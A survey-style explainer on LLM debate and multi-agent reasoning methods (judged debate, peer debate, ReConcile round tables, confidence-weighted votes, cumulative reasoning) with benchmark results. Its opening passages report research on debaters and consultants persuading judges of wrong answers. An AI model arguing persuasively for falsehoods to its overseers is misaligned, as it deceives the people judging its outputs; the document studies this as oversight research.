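A judge rewards whatever convinces it, which may not be the truth. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that misleading arguments might let a compelling lie beat the correct answer on questions such as which immigration policy is better.

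Khan and colleagues' best reply to this objection is that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. More persuasive consultants, who argue without an opponent, improved more at defending wrong answers and made judges less accurate. The presence of an opponent seems to explain the difference. Kenton and colleagues also found that every debater did better when defending the right answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with skill, and stronger debaters improved the judge's accuracy only a little. The trend that Khan and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on QuALITY and its quotations.

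In these experiments the models only followed prompts, whereas Irving and colleagues had proposed training them through debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reviews a 2024 experiment that trained debaters against copies of themselves, again on QuALITY. Judge accuracy rose by about 4%. This supports the proposal but leaves open whether training would help when the judge sees everything the debaters see.

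Model judges also have biases unrelated to the question being debated. Khan and colleagues found that their judges preferred longer arguments, favoured an answer because of its position, were overconfident, and sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to. The researchers limited the length of arguments and had each debate judged twice, with the order reversed the second time. Kenton and colleagues found that reversing the order did not significantly change average accuracy, and recommend randomising it instead. In Khan and colleagues' debates, taking a majority of three verdicts raised one judge's accuracy by 4 points. In consultancy, where the same judge was right little more than half the time, extra votes slightly lowered accuracy.

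Judges may also favour their own model. In Liang and colleagues' translation debates, a GPT-4 judge chose GPT-4 over GPT-3.5-Turbo 136 times out of 200 when GPT-4 was the negative debater and 120 times when it was the affirmative. The researchers took this as bias, but GPT-4 was also the better translator, so the judge may simply have picked the better translations.

### The cost of forced disagreement

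Liang and colleagues chose questions on which a model's first answer is usually wrong. On easier questions, the instruction to disagree sends the negative debater against an answer that is usually right. Let a be the share of first answers that are correct, k the share of those that survive the debate, and f the share of wrong first answers that the debate corrects. Then

accuracy after debate = a·k + (1 − a)·f

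and debate helps only if (1 − a)·f is greater than a·(1 − k). Suppose a debate overturns 5% of correct first answers. If 26% of first answers are correct, as on the puzzles, it needs to fix fewer than 2% of the wrong ones to break even. If 87% are correct, it has to fix a third of them.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of debate on openPangu-Embedded-7B, a recent 7-billion-parameter model. It compares debate with a single pass and with reflection, in which the model criticises its own answer and revises it. GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and HumanEval tests the ability to write short programs.

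| Benchmark | Single pass | Debate before a judge | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | 61.7% | 48.4% | 67.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86.9% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| HumanEval | 84.1% | 78.7% | 89.0% |

Debate before a judge lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks, and on ARC-Challenge it used more tokens on average than any other multi-agent method in the study. Reflection, the kind of self-review that Liang and colleagues meant to improve on, raised accuracy on all three. The debate results cover only one model, with its long-reasoning mode off. With that mode on, a single pass reached 65.9%, 90.0% and 95.7% on the three benchmarks.

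High initial accuracy does not fully explain the 13-point loss on GSM-Hard. If the affirmative debater's first answers were about as accurate as a single pass, the debate must have changed at least 22% of the correct ones to wrong ones. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to interference on tasks that need precise reasoning towards one answer. A debater's explanation can show a judge why Alice's average speed is not 2, but the judge may have no easy way to tell which of two long multiplications is right.

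Softer wording did not prevent these losses. Li and colleagues used the same mild general instruction as Liang and colleagues, but still instructed the negative debater to disagree in its opening prompt. They also describe a judge that rules on the complete transcript, so early stopping may not have protected correct first answers.

Another remedy is to let the debaters choose their answers. Kenton and colleagues tested a partial version in which one debater defended the answer it preferred and the other had to oppose it. Judges rejected wrong answers much more often than when a lone consultant chose what to defend, but they also rejected more right ones. That trade-off matters when the first debater is usually right. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, it chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have scored 84%. Irving and colleagues'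 original rules allow both debaters to give the same answer, so neither has to attack a correct one. Kenton and colleagues propose testing that version, but their own experiments always kept the two sides opposed.

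## How does multi-agent debate among peers work?

Multi-agent debate has no assigned sides and no judge. Agents therefore do not have to attack answers they would otherwise accept, but they must find the mistakes in one another's work themselves. Most later versions follow the procedure of Du and colleagues. The agents, which usually receive the same prompt, first answer independently. In each later round, they read one another's full answers from the previous round and all revise at the same time. If they still disagree after the last round, a majority vote decides the answer.

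### Two worked examples

In one of Du and colleagues' examples, two agents must count the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. In round one, the second agent finds the correct total, 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. The first agent wrongly treats the number of rubies as an unknown, x, and writes the number of emeralds as 2(x − 35) instead of 2x. It then guesses that x is 40 and answers 225.

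In round two, after reading the other solution, the first agent corrects its ruby count to 140. It still subtracts 35 from the emeralds, which gives 245 emeralds and a total of 560. The second agent keeps its answer of 595. In round three, the first agent also answers 595.

A vote after round one would have tied between 225 and 595. The first agent's answer of 560 suggests that it reworked the problem using part of the other solution. Its last answer is harder to interpret, because the agent only says it agrees with the second agent and does not recalculate the emeralds. It may have found its second mistake or just deferred to the other agent.

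Debate can also produce an answer that no agent gave at first. In another problem, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. After 40% of the download, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT gave the correct answer, 160, which no vote over the first answers could have produced. On a set of 20 GSM8K problems, Bard solved 11, ChatGPT solved 14, and the two solved 17 when they debated.

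### How the prompt affects stubbornness

Du and colleagues tried two prompts for asking agents to revise their answers. The "short" prompt asks for an update "based off the opinion of other agents", and the "long" prompt tells the agent to use those opinions "as additional advice". The names refer to the length of the debates the prompts produce.

With the long prompt, agents held to their own answers more and took more rounds to agree, but their final answers were more accurate. Du and colleagues found the models fairly agreeable in general, perhaps because developers train them to follow instructions and match human preferences. In some debates, the agents agreed on a wrong answer and confidently confirmed it.

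### The original results and newer tests

The main experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo and two rounds of debate. The arithmetic problems were expressions such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27. Each of the two benchmarks had 100 questions.

| Method | Calls per question | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 67.0% ± 4.7 | 77.0% ± 4.2 |
| Majority vote | 3 | 69.0% ± 4.6 | 81.0% ± 3.9 |
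| Debate | 6 | 81.8% ± 2.3 | 85.0% ± 3.5 |

On GSM8K, debate got four more questions right than the vote, and the error ranges overlap. The difference on arithmetic is much larger than the error ranges.

Debate also made twice as many calls as the vote, so extra computation may explain some of its gain. On arithmetic, a vote over three calls scored only 2 points higher than a single call, so three more votes would probably not have closed the gap of nearly 13 points with debate. On GSM8K, the vote scored 4 points higher than a single call, so three more votes might have closed the gap.

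Debate raised accuracy on MMLU from 63.9% to 71.1%. It also improved short biographies of computer scientists from 66.0% to 73.8% on a measure of agreement with known facts, because agents tended to drop or change details they disagreed on. Du and colleagues did not compare debate with voting on these tasks because, they said, individual responses are hard to compare. That is true of biographies, but MMLU's multiple-choice answers are easy to count.

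Newer tests give mixed results. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether articles of the Japanese Civil Code supported a legal statement, using 264 questions from three years of a competition. With Qwen3-8B, debate followed by a vote scored 89.4%, compared with 83.0% for three-sample self-consistency. With the stronger Qwen3-32B, self-consistency scored 90.0% and the better of two debate versions scored 88.6%. With Llama 3.1 8B, debate lowered accuracy from 73.1% to at most 68.5%, as agents accepted one another's mistakes.

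Even the gain for Qwen3-8B does not isolate the effect of discussion, because the debating agents had different expert roles, while the self-consistency samples came from one prompt at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little variety to vote on. Other researchers have since tested debate against stronger voting baselines. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that repeated discussion among copies of one model does not necessarily beat a vote over their first answers.

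### More agents and more rounds

Du and colleagues found that accuracy on arithmetic rose as they added agents to a two-round debate. With three agents, it also rose with each round up to the fourth and then levelled off. *GroupDebate* (2024), which also used GPT-3.5, found that accuracy fell after four rounds.

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, varied the number of agents and the number of rounds separately on StrategyQA. With three rounds, accuracy rose slightly as the group grew from one agent to ten. With three agents, it fell slightly as discussion grew from one round to ten, apart from an unexplained jump in the tenth. They recommend adding agents instead of rounds. They also note that adding agents resembles drawing more samples for self-consistency, so some of the benefit may come from the vote.

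The *L-MAD* experiments found the same pattern with Qwen3-8B, using two to five agents and up to five rounds. One case shows how a longer discussion can do harm. Three agents assessed the statement that a creditor holding land as security pays the land's management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. The relevant article assigns those costs to the creditor, and all three agents correctly accepted the statement in round one. In round two, one agent objected that the article does not contain the words "unless provided otherwise". The other two agreed, and the final answer was wrong.

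Both studies used a different procedure from Du and colleagues. In Kaesberg and colleagues' default version, the agents speak in turn, so the first agent's draft shapes the others' replies. Requiring every agent to write its own first draft raised StrategyQA accuracy by 3.3% on average. Collective Improvement, a version in which agents draft independently and then see only the previous round's solutions, raised it by 7.4%. This version is close to Du and colleagues' procedure.

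These changes also made the agents' final answers more varied, which Kaesberg and colleagues consider the reason for the gains. However, variety alone was not enough, since a prompt telling agents to be critical made their answers about as varied as Collective Improvement did but raised accuracy by only 1.1%.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested long debates among eight copies of GPT-4o-mini. The copies first answered independently. In each round, each copy read two others' answers, and all the copies revised their own simultaneously. Stopping after three rounds gave an average accuracy of 77.3% on five benchmarks and used about 12,400 tokens per question. Continuing for 14 rounds gave 76.9% and used about 57,400 tokens. Accuracy was close to its peak from round two to round five.

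The effect of extra rounds also depends on the model and the task, so stopping early saves tokens but can lower accuracy. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 scored 91.3% after three rounds and 96.0% after 14. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, the newer GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 58.7% after three rounds to 54.7% after 14.

### Voting and consensus

The agents also need a rule for ending the discussion. Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven such rules. Under the three consensus rules, discussion stops once more than half, more than two thirds, or all of the agents agree. Under the four voting rules, the agents discuss for three rounds and then vote on the proposed solutions. Depending on the rule, each agent picks one solution, ranks them all, divides points among them, or approves any number of them.

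Approval voting worked badly because agents tended to approve nearly everything. On MMLU, 59% of discussions using approval voting had not produced a decision after five rounds. The table therefore compares the average of the other three voting rules with the three consensus rules and a single chain of thought. MuSR consists of murder mysteries. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the passage does not answer. Its score measures overlap with the reference answer.

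| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B: single | Voting | Consensus | Llama 3 70B: single | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

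Kaesberg and colleagues conclude from the smaller model's results that consensus suits the three knowledge tests at the top, where it led by 2.8 points on average, and that voting suits the three reasoning tests below, where it led by 13.2. Much of the 13.2-point lead comes from MuSR, where the smaller model failed to follow the prompt under consensus. The larger model followed it, and voting's lead disappeared. The only large difference that appears at both model sizes is on SQuAD 2.0. With the larger model, a single chain of thought beat both consensus and voting on four of the six benchmarks.

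Discussion length also varied with the decision rule. Voting could not begin until round three, so those discussions lasted 3.38 rounds on average, compared with 1.42 under consensus. This may explain some of the difference between the rules.

In the *L-MAD* tests, consensus did better than voting with the two Qwen3 models of 30 billion parameters or more, while voting did better with both 8-billion-parameter models. *L-MAD* suggests that weaker agents agree too readily when they have to reach a consensus. But Kaesberg and colleagues found that consensus helped an 8-billion-parameter model on knowledge tests, so neither task type nor model size reliably predicts which rule will work.

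### Ways to reduce the reading

In a full exchange, each of M agents reads the other M − 1 agents' answers in every round after the first, for a total of M(M − 1)(T − 1) readings over T rounds. Five agents debating for four rounds write 20 answers but do 60 readings, and many of the answers repeat the same argument. Researchers have tried to reduce the reading by changing which agents read which answers and what the program passes on.

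In *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, Li, Du and colleagues (2024) arranged six GPT-3.5 agents in a ring, where each read only its two neighbours' answers. On 100 algebra problems from MATH, accuracy was 66.0%, compared with 64.0% when every agent read all the others' answers, and the agents read 41.5% fewer input tokens. On GSM8K, both arrangements scored 84.5%. Intermediate numbers of connections gave 67.5% and 63.0% on MATH. Accuracy showed no consistent trend with the number of connections, so these results are stronger evidence for the saving in tokens than for any gain in accuracy.

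Li, Du and colleagues suggest two reasons why agents can read fewer of each other's answers without doing worse. In a test on three GSM8K questions, showing an agent more answers helped when most of them were right but misled it when most were wrong. Agents with fewer connections also took longer to agree, and agents rarely change their answers once they all agree.

Choosing the connections between agents more carefully has made little difference to accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues found that average accuracy over 14 rounds was 76.3% with a fixed ring, 76.9% with two peers drawn at random each round, and 76.3% with connections learned from practice questions. All three used nearly the same number of tokens. The choice may matter more when agents differ in ability. Li, Du and colleagues had one GPT-3.5 agent and five weaker agents judge which of two responses was less harmful. Accuracy was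 67.0% with the stronger agent at the centre of the network and 65.8% with it at the edge.

*GroupDebate* divides the agents into small groups that each debate for two rounds. A model then summarises each group's answers, and every agent reads the summaries before the next group discussion. With six agents and four rounds on GSM8K, GroupDebate scored 92% and used 15,823 tokens per question. Ordinary debate, in which the agents also read summaries, scored 90% and used 27,590 tokens.

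**Summarised messages.** When a debate had five or more agents, the other agents' full answers no longer fitted in the context, so Du and colleagues had ChatGPT condense them into a single message. Accuracy was higher with the summaries than with the full answers. The model that writes the summary still has to read every answer, and it reads each one several times if it writes a separate summary for each agent, as in the *GroupDebate* version of ordinary debate.

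*HEDGE* (Abaskohi, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) replaces the transcript with a shared memory. A model splits the agents' answers into single claims, and a small trained network decides whether to store each claim, set it aside or discard it. The memory also records which claims support or refute others. With GPT-4o-mini, this system was on average 5.0 points more accurate across seven benchmarks than the strongest competing multi-agent system. It used 48% less memory and 34% fewer rounds, but these figures do not measure total tokens, and extracting and linking the claims requires extra model calls.

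Motger and colleagues describe a method called CIPHER, in which agents communicate in numbers instead of text. The agents send each other weighted averages of the numerical codes that represent tokens inside the model, and the program converts these averages back into words only at the end.

*S²-MAD* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows each agent only the answers that differ from its own and from those it has already received. A program extracts the final answers and removes the repeats. An agent with nothing left to read skips the round, and the debate ends when all the agents agree. In the paper's opening example, a problem about hotel laundry, two agents answer 1,200 pieces with nearly the same reasoning and a third answers 720. In a full exchange, the third agent would read the same argument twice.

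The saving is therefore largest on easy questions, where most agents agree from the start. With five GPT-4 agents and up to four rounds on GSM8K, the method scored 94.2% and used 2,780 tokens per question, while ordinary debate scored 93.3% and used 50,400. In a separate test with GPT-3.5, turning off the filter raised accuracy from 85.6% to 87.6% but nearly tripled token use. The repeated answers may still contain some useful information, perhaps because they show an agent how widely the others share a view.

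In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pass on the answers that differ most from one another and from the majority. They report that this helps most in large groups, where sharing every answer produces the most repetition.

Zeng and colleagues also tested three of these changes under the same conditions, with five GPT-4 agents and four rounds. The table gives accuracy and the number of tokens per question (in thousands).

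| Version | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain of thought | 92.8%, 0.4k | 73.0%, 0.7k | 83.7%, 0.4k |
| Full exchange | 93.3%, 50.4k | 78.7%, 70.9k | 90.8%, 61.7k |
| Sparse connections | 93.0%, 24.4k | 79.3%, 59.5k | 91.5%, 48.2k |
| Subgroups | 94.3%, 21.4k | 76.7%, 36.8k | 87.8%, 25.3k |
| Disagreements only | 94.2%, 2.8k | 77.3%, 11.2k | 88.1%, 4.7k |

Sparse connections matched the accuracy of the full exchange on all three benchmarks but saved only 16% of the tokens on MATH. Subgroups and the disagreement filter saved more tokens, but each lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points on MATH and MMLU. In the *GroupDebate* experiments with GPT-3.5, subgroups had raised MMLU accuracy from 64% to 80%, but that gain did not carry over to GPT-4. On GSM8K, a single chain of thought already scored 92.8%, and even the form of debate that used the fewest tokens needed about seven times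 as many to gain 1.4 points.

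## How does round-table discussion among different models work?

Copies of one model often make the same mistakes, so they may have little to correct in one another's answers. Round-table discussion uses models from different developers because they are more likely to get different questions wrong. Chen and colleagues built their version, ReConcile, from three 2023 models: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2.

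### The three phases

In the first phase, each model independently gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence.

The second phase is a discussion of up to three rounds, which ends early if all the models agree. The prompt for each round groups the previous answers (for example, two "yes" and one "no"), followed by each model's explanation and confidence.

The prompt also contains human-written explanations that have corrected the other models. Chen and colleagues found them by looking for questions that a model got wrong alone but right when given a person's explanation. For example, ChatGPT answered that the tongue is not part of a creature's head, then changed its answer when given the explanation that the tongue is inside the mouth and the mouth is part of the head. Bard and Claude 2 then received this example as a guide to persuading ChatGPT. The researchers used four examples per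 model and left them out on benchmarks that lack human explanations.

In the third phase, a weighted vote decides the team's answer.

### How the vote can overturn a majority

Language models tend to state high confidence whether they are right or wrong. ReConcile therefore converts each stated confidence p into a weight f(p) so that high values end up further apart.

| Stated confidence | Weight |
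|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to just under 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Between 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or less | 0.1 |

The team's answer is the answer a with the largest total weight:

team answer = argmax over a of Σ f(pᵢ) · 1(aᵢ = a), summed over the models i

where aᵢ is model i's answer, and 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if that answer is a and 0 if it is not.

Suppose ChatGPT and Bard answer 3 to the cookie problem, each with a confidence of 0.75, and Claude 2 answers 6 with a confidence of 0.95. The conversion gives each vote for 3 a weight of 0.3, for a total of 0.6, and the vote for 6 a weight of 0.8, so the team answers 6. Without the conversion, 3 would win by 1.5 to 0.95.

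However, one model cannot outvote the other two if they agree and each states a confidence of at least 0.8. Their combined weight is then at least 1.0, and the third model can at best tie with them.

On 100 StrategyQA questions, the weighted vote scored 79.0%, a plain majority 77.1%, and the single most confident answer 74.7%. The weighted vote therefore beat the majority by about two questions. Chen and colleagues chose the weights after comparing five sets of them on StrategyQA and GSM8K, which may slightly inflate the result.

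### The original results

The main tests used 100 questions per benchmark. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, AQuA consists of algebra word problems, and date understanding requires working out a date from a short description.

| Method | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Date understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, one call | 73.7% | 66.7% | 79.3% | 60.3% | 78.7% |
| ChatGPT, self-consistency | 73.3% | 73.0% | 82.7% | 60.3% | 69.3% |
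| ChatGPT, nine-sample self-consistency | 74.7% | 73.3% | 85.7% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| Best debate among copies | 71.3% | 68.3% | 83.0% | 65.3% | 75.3% |
| ReConcile | 79.0% | 74.7% | 85.3% | 66.0% | 86.7% |

ReConcile beat the best debate by 7.7 points on StrategyQA and 11.4 on date understanding. On both benchmarks, though, that debate was among copies of Claude 2 and did worse than a single call to Claude 2, which ReConcile beat by 5.3 and 8.0 points, respectively.

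The self-consistency baseline is also weak on dates because it used only ChatGPT, which scored 67.7% there with one call. Chen and colleagues did not test self-consistency with Claude 2 or a vote over repeated samples from all three models, so their results do not show whether ReConcile beats the best vote those models could have produced. On GSM8K, nine samples from ChatGPT alone did as well as the round table.

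With only 100 questions, a score of 79% has a standard error of about 4 points, which is larger than several of the differences in the table. Chen and colleagues repeated two of the tests on the full test sets. ReConcile scored 78.4% on StrategyQA, against 72.7% for Claude 2 alone, and 84.5% on date understanding, against 77.9%, so the small sample does not explain its lead over a single model.

The scheme also worked with stronger members. A round table that included GPT-4 scored 87.7% on StrategyQA, compared with 75.6% for GPT-4 alone and 83.7% for a debate among GPT-4 copies. A round table of GPT-4, Claude 2 and the specialist model DeepSeekMath scored 58.3% on MATH, compared with 50.5% for DeepSeekMath alone.

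### Mixing models or talking?

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on StrategyQA after each round, which helps separate the effect of combining three models from the effect of discussion.

| Stage | ChatGPT | Bard | Claude 2 | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 71.0% | 71.7% | 73.7% | 74.3% |
| One discussion round | 71.3% | 77.7% | 75.3% | 77.0% |
| Two discussion rounds | 76.7% | 77.3% | 77.7% | 79.0% |
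| Three discussion rounds | 77.0% | 76.7% | 77.0% | 78.7% |

A vote over the models' first answers scored only 0.6 points higher than Claude 2 alone. Two rounds of discussion then added 4.7 points, so most of the gain came after the models had read one another's answers.

Discussion among three copies of ChatGPT did not bring the same benefit. The full procedure scored 72.2%, no better than the 73.3% that ChatGPT reached with self-consistency. In this experiment, discussion seems to have helped because the models were different. Bard's and Claude 2's first answers were at most 2.7 points more accurate than ChatGPT's, so stronger individual models probably don't explain the whole 6.8-point gap between the mixed and single-model groups.

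However, the discussion used more calls than the first vote, so further independent samples from the three models might have produced part of the 4.7-point gain. Chen and colleagues found that explanations from different models were less similar in meaning than those from copies of ChatGPT (0.87 against 0.91 on an automatic measure), but this does not show whether the models were wrong on different questions.

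Removing the other parts of ReConcile had smaller effects than removing the mixture of models. Accuracy fell to 77.7% without confidence, 76.7% without grouped answers and 74.5% without the human-written examples. The examples also appeared in the first prompt, where they may have improved the first answers. ChatGPT scored 71.0% on its first answers, compared with 67.3% in the separate single-call test. So although 74.5% is almost the same as the 74.3% for the vote before discussion, it doesn't show that discussion is useless without the examples.

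Randomly chosen human explanations raised accuracy only from 74.5% to 75.0%, so the benefit came mainly from choosing explanations that had corrected a model's answer. The need for such explanations makes ReConcile harder to apply to a new task, since someone has to write them and test them on each model. Explanations are not always necessary, because the date-understanding discussions used none.

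An explanation that changes a model's answer may also be false. In one example, the question is whether an astrologer would focus on the densest terrestrial planet for a Friday horoscope. Claude 2 first answered no, reasoning that astrologers do not focus on Earth for Fridays. It switched to yes, which the benchmark marks as correct, after receiving a human explanation that Venus, the planet associated with Friday, is the densest. Earth is denser than Venus, so Claude 2 had switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

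### How far can a vote rely on confidence?

ReConcile uses the same conversion table for every model, although a confidence of 0.9 may be more reliable from one model than from another. Lin and Hooi (2025) criticise this in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* and instead fit a correction on held-out questions. They tested it in debates between two different models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Microsoft's Phi-4.

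On MMLU, that pair reached 80.5% accuracy when they debated without confidence scores. With confidence scores computed from the probabilities of the answer tokens, accuracy was 80.1% before correction and 83.5% after. With confidence scores that the models stated themselves, it was 82.9% before correction and 83.4% after.

The uncorrected probabilities did badly because they were often higher for the wrong model. Lin and Hooi looked at questions that only one of the two models got right and on which their confidence scores differed. In the first round, the correct model had the higher score 61% of the time without correction and 67% with it. After one round of debate, it had the higher score 27% of the time without correction, which is worse than chance, and 57% with it.

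Part of the gain may come from how debates were settled when the two models still disagreed. The version without confidence scores picked an answer at random, while the other versions picked the more confident one. But with corrected scores, each model's own final answers on MMLU also improved by 2 to 3 points, so the scores seem to have helped during the discussion too. Even with confidence scores, a debate was not always better than one model alone. On BIGGSM, a set of hard calculation problems, Phi-4 scored 76.0% alone and at most 74.8% in a debate with GPT-4o-mini.

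*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives a simple mathematical model of how confidence spreads. Each agent keeps a running total for every possible answer. When it reads a peer's answer, it adds the peer's confidence to that answer's total. If one peer answers 6 with a confidence of 0.9 and another answers 3 with 0.4, the total for 6 grows by 0.9 and the total for 3 by 0.4. A wrong answer stated with 0.9 confidence adds as much to its total as a right one, so the confidence scores must separate right answers from wrong ones, as in weighted self-consistency.

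Confidence scores can improve a vote without being well calibrated. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), a vote over 16 samples from GPT-4.1-nano improved when each sample was weighted by its stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. The paper treats this as evidence that the scores rank answers usefully, but not that they are accurate probabilities.

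A program can also use confidence to decide whether to use the result of a discussion. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026), each of two agents keeps its first answer unless the debate raises its confidence by more than a learned threshold. The program measures the rise in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so an increase from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as about 0.98. Another version takes a weighted vote over four answers, two from before the debate and two from after it, so the first answers can outweigh the later ones if the debate went wrong.

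### Re-tests with newer models

*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a round table with a plain vote among the same mix of models, a comparison missing from the original study. The experiment used four small open models, Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Phi-4, on 1,619 questions from seven benchmarks. Both methods used 12 model calls per question. For the vote, each model drew three independent samples. In the ReConcile round table, each model answered once and then revised its answer in two discussion rounds.

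ReConcile scored 69.5% on average and the vote 69.0%. ReConcile used 33,600 tokens per question, 2.1 times as many as the vote. It led by 4.9 points on medical cases and 3.1 on GPQA Diamond, but trailed by 5.5 on stories in which the model must work out where a person would look for an object. Parulekar and colleagues suggest the models may have converged on a shared error on these stories.

This version of ReConcile had no human-written examples and listed the answers one by one instead of grouping them. Both changes lowered accuracy in the original ablations. It also made all 12 calls on every question, whereas the original stops once the models agree. The full procedure might therefore be somewhat more accurate and use fewer calls. Even so, the result makes it doubtful that the large leads of 2023 would hold against a vote among the same models.

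A round table can also do worse than its best member. *Skill-Based Mixture-of-Experts* (Chen, Yun and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with ReConcile, tested ReConcile again. The test used the three best models for each benchmark from a pool of 16, most with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and allowed nine calls per question.

| Method | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro | MedMCQA | GPQA Diamond | Average |
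|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, one call | 55.9% | 54.9% | 55.4% | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| Best model, five votes | 67.8% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 53.5% | 58.7% |
| ReConcile, top three models | 50.0% | 56.5% | 60.7% | 48.0% | 53.8% |

ReConcile won only on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. On average it scored no higher than one call to the best model, and nearly 5 points lower than a vote over five of that model's answers. The largest loss was on AIME, where one model was especially strong, so weaker answers from the second- and third-best models may have pulled the result down.

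Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *MedAgentBoard*, found a similar loss on 200 questions from medical licensing exams. ReConcile, with DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models, scored 78.0%, while DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 87.3% with one chain of thought and 89.9% with self-consistency. The test does not show whether the loss came from the discussion, from adding the Qwen models, or from both.

In the same study, ReConcile did better than DeepSeek-V3 alone at predicting from hospital records which COVID-19 patients would die. It ranked a patient who died above one who survived 93.6% of the time, compared with 89.7% for DeepSeek-V3. The study had no voting baseline for this task, and a conventional prediction model trained on such records reached 99.0%.

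### Mixed models without discussion

Some newer systems keep the mixture of models but drop the discussion. Chen, Yun and colleagues' own system, Skill-MoE, identifies the skills a question needs, such as algebra or probability, and selects three models with a good record on those skills. Each answers once, and another model combines their answers. Skill-MoE averaged 62.4% on the four benchmarks above. Adding three rounds of discussion before the answers were combined barely changed its accuracy, which went from 63.7% to 63.8% on MMLU-Pro and from 57.8% to 57.7% on GPQA Diamond. When a less suitable model combined the answers, discussion raised accuracy by about 2 points on MMLU-Pro but lowered it by 1 point on GPQA Diamond.

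*Roundtable Policy*, by Yao, Dong and colleagues (2025), relies on each member's past performance instead of its stated confidence. Grader models score each member's past answers from −100 to 100, and the program stores the average scores, with their uncertainty, in a table for each type of task. The members answer a new question independently, and a final model reads their answers and the table, then writes a combined answer. The method also works for long texts such as research proposals, where a program cannot count votes.

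Yao and colleagues report an average gain of 13% over single models on a set of science questions. Some of those single models were weak, and the gain over the best one, GPT-4o, was smaller. GPT-4o averaged about 80 points across the nine subject areas, and the combined system averaged about 83. In biology, the combined system scored 47.6, below eight of its nine members, so a good track record did not ensure that the final model chose or combined the answers well.

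## How does cumulative reasoning work?

Cumulative reasoning checks each step before later steps can build on it. In the discussion schemes, agents exchange complete answers, so an early mistake has usually affected the rest of a solution by the time another agent reads it.

On logic questions, Zhang and colleagues give the proposer the premises and a hypothesis. The proposer must deduce one new statement that helps to judge the hypothesis, without repeating a premise or using outside knowledge. The verifier receives the premises and the new statement, but not the hypothesis, and checks only whether the deduction is valid. The reporter then uses the premises and the accepted statements to label the hypothesis true, false or unknown. In the general design, the reporter also decides when it has enough information to answer, but in the main logic tests the researchers fixed the number of intermediate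 statements at two.

### Does Rock have wings?

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a puzzle adapted from FOLIO. It has five premises:

1. All monkeys are mammals.
2. Every animal is either a monkey or a bird.
3. All birds can fly.
4. Anything that can fly has wings.
5. Rock is an animal but not a mammal.

The proposer might begin with "Rock is a monkey", reasoning that every animal is a monkey or a bird. The verifier should reject this, because premise 2 also allows Rock to be a bird. The proposer might then write that anything that is not a mammal is not a monkey. This follows from premise 1, so the verifier accepts it. The full derivation needs six accepted statements.

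| Step | Accepted statement | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| a | Anything that is not a mammal is not a monkey | Premise 1 |
| b | Rock is not a monkey | Step a, premise 5 |
| c | Rock is a monkey or a bird | Premises 2 and 5 |
| d | Rock is a bird | Steps b and c |
| e | Rock can fly | Step d, premise 3 |
| f | Rock has wings | Step e, premise 4 |

After step f, the reporter answers that Rock has wings.

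The last column describes a directed acyclic graph. Each point is a statement, and arrows run from it to the statements that depend on it. "Acyclic" means that no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. *Graph of Verification* (2025) explains that this prevents a statement from supporting itself, even indirectly. A single line of steps would not show that step d depends on both b and c, which do not depend on each other.

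### Chains, trees and graphs

A chain of thought could contain the same six statements, but the model would write them in one pass with no separate check.

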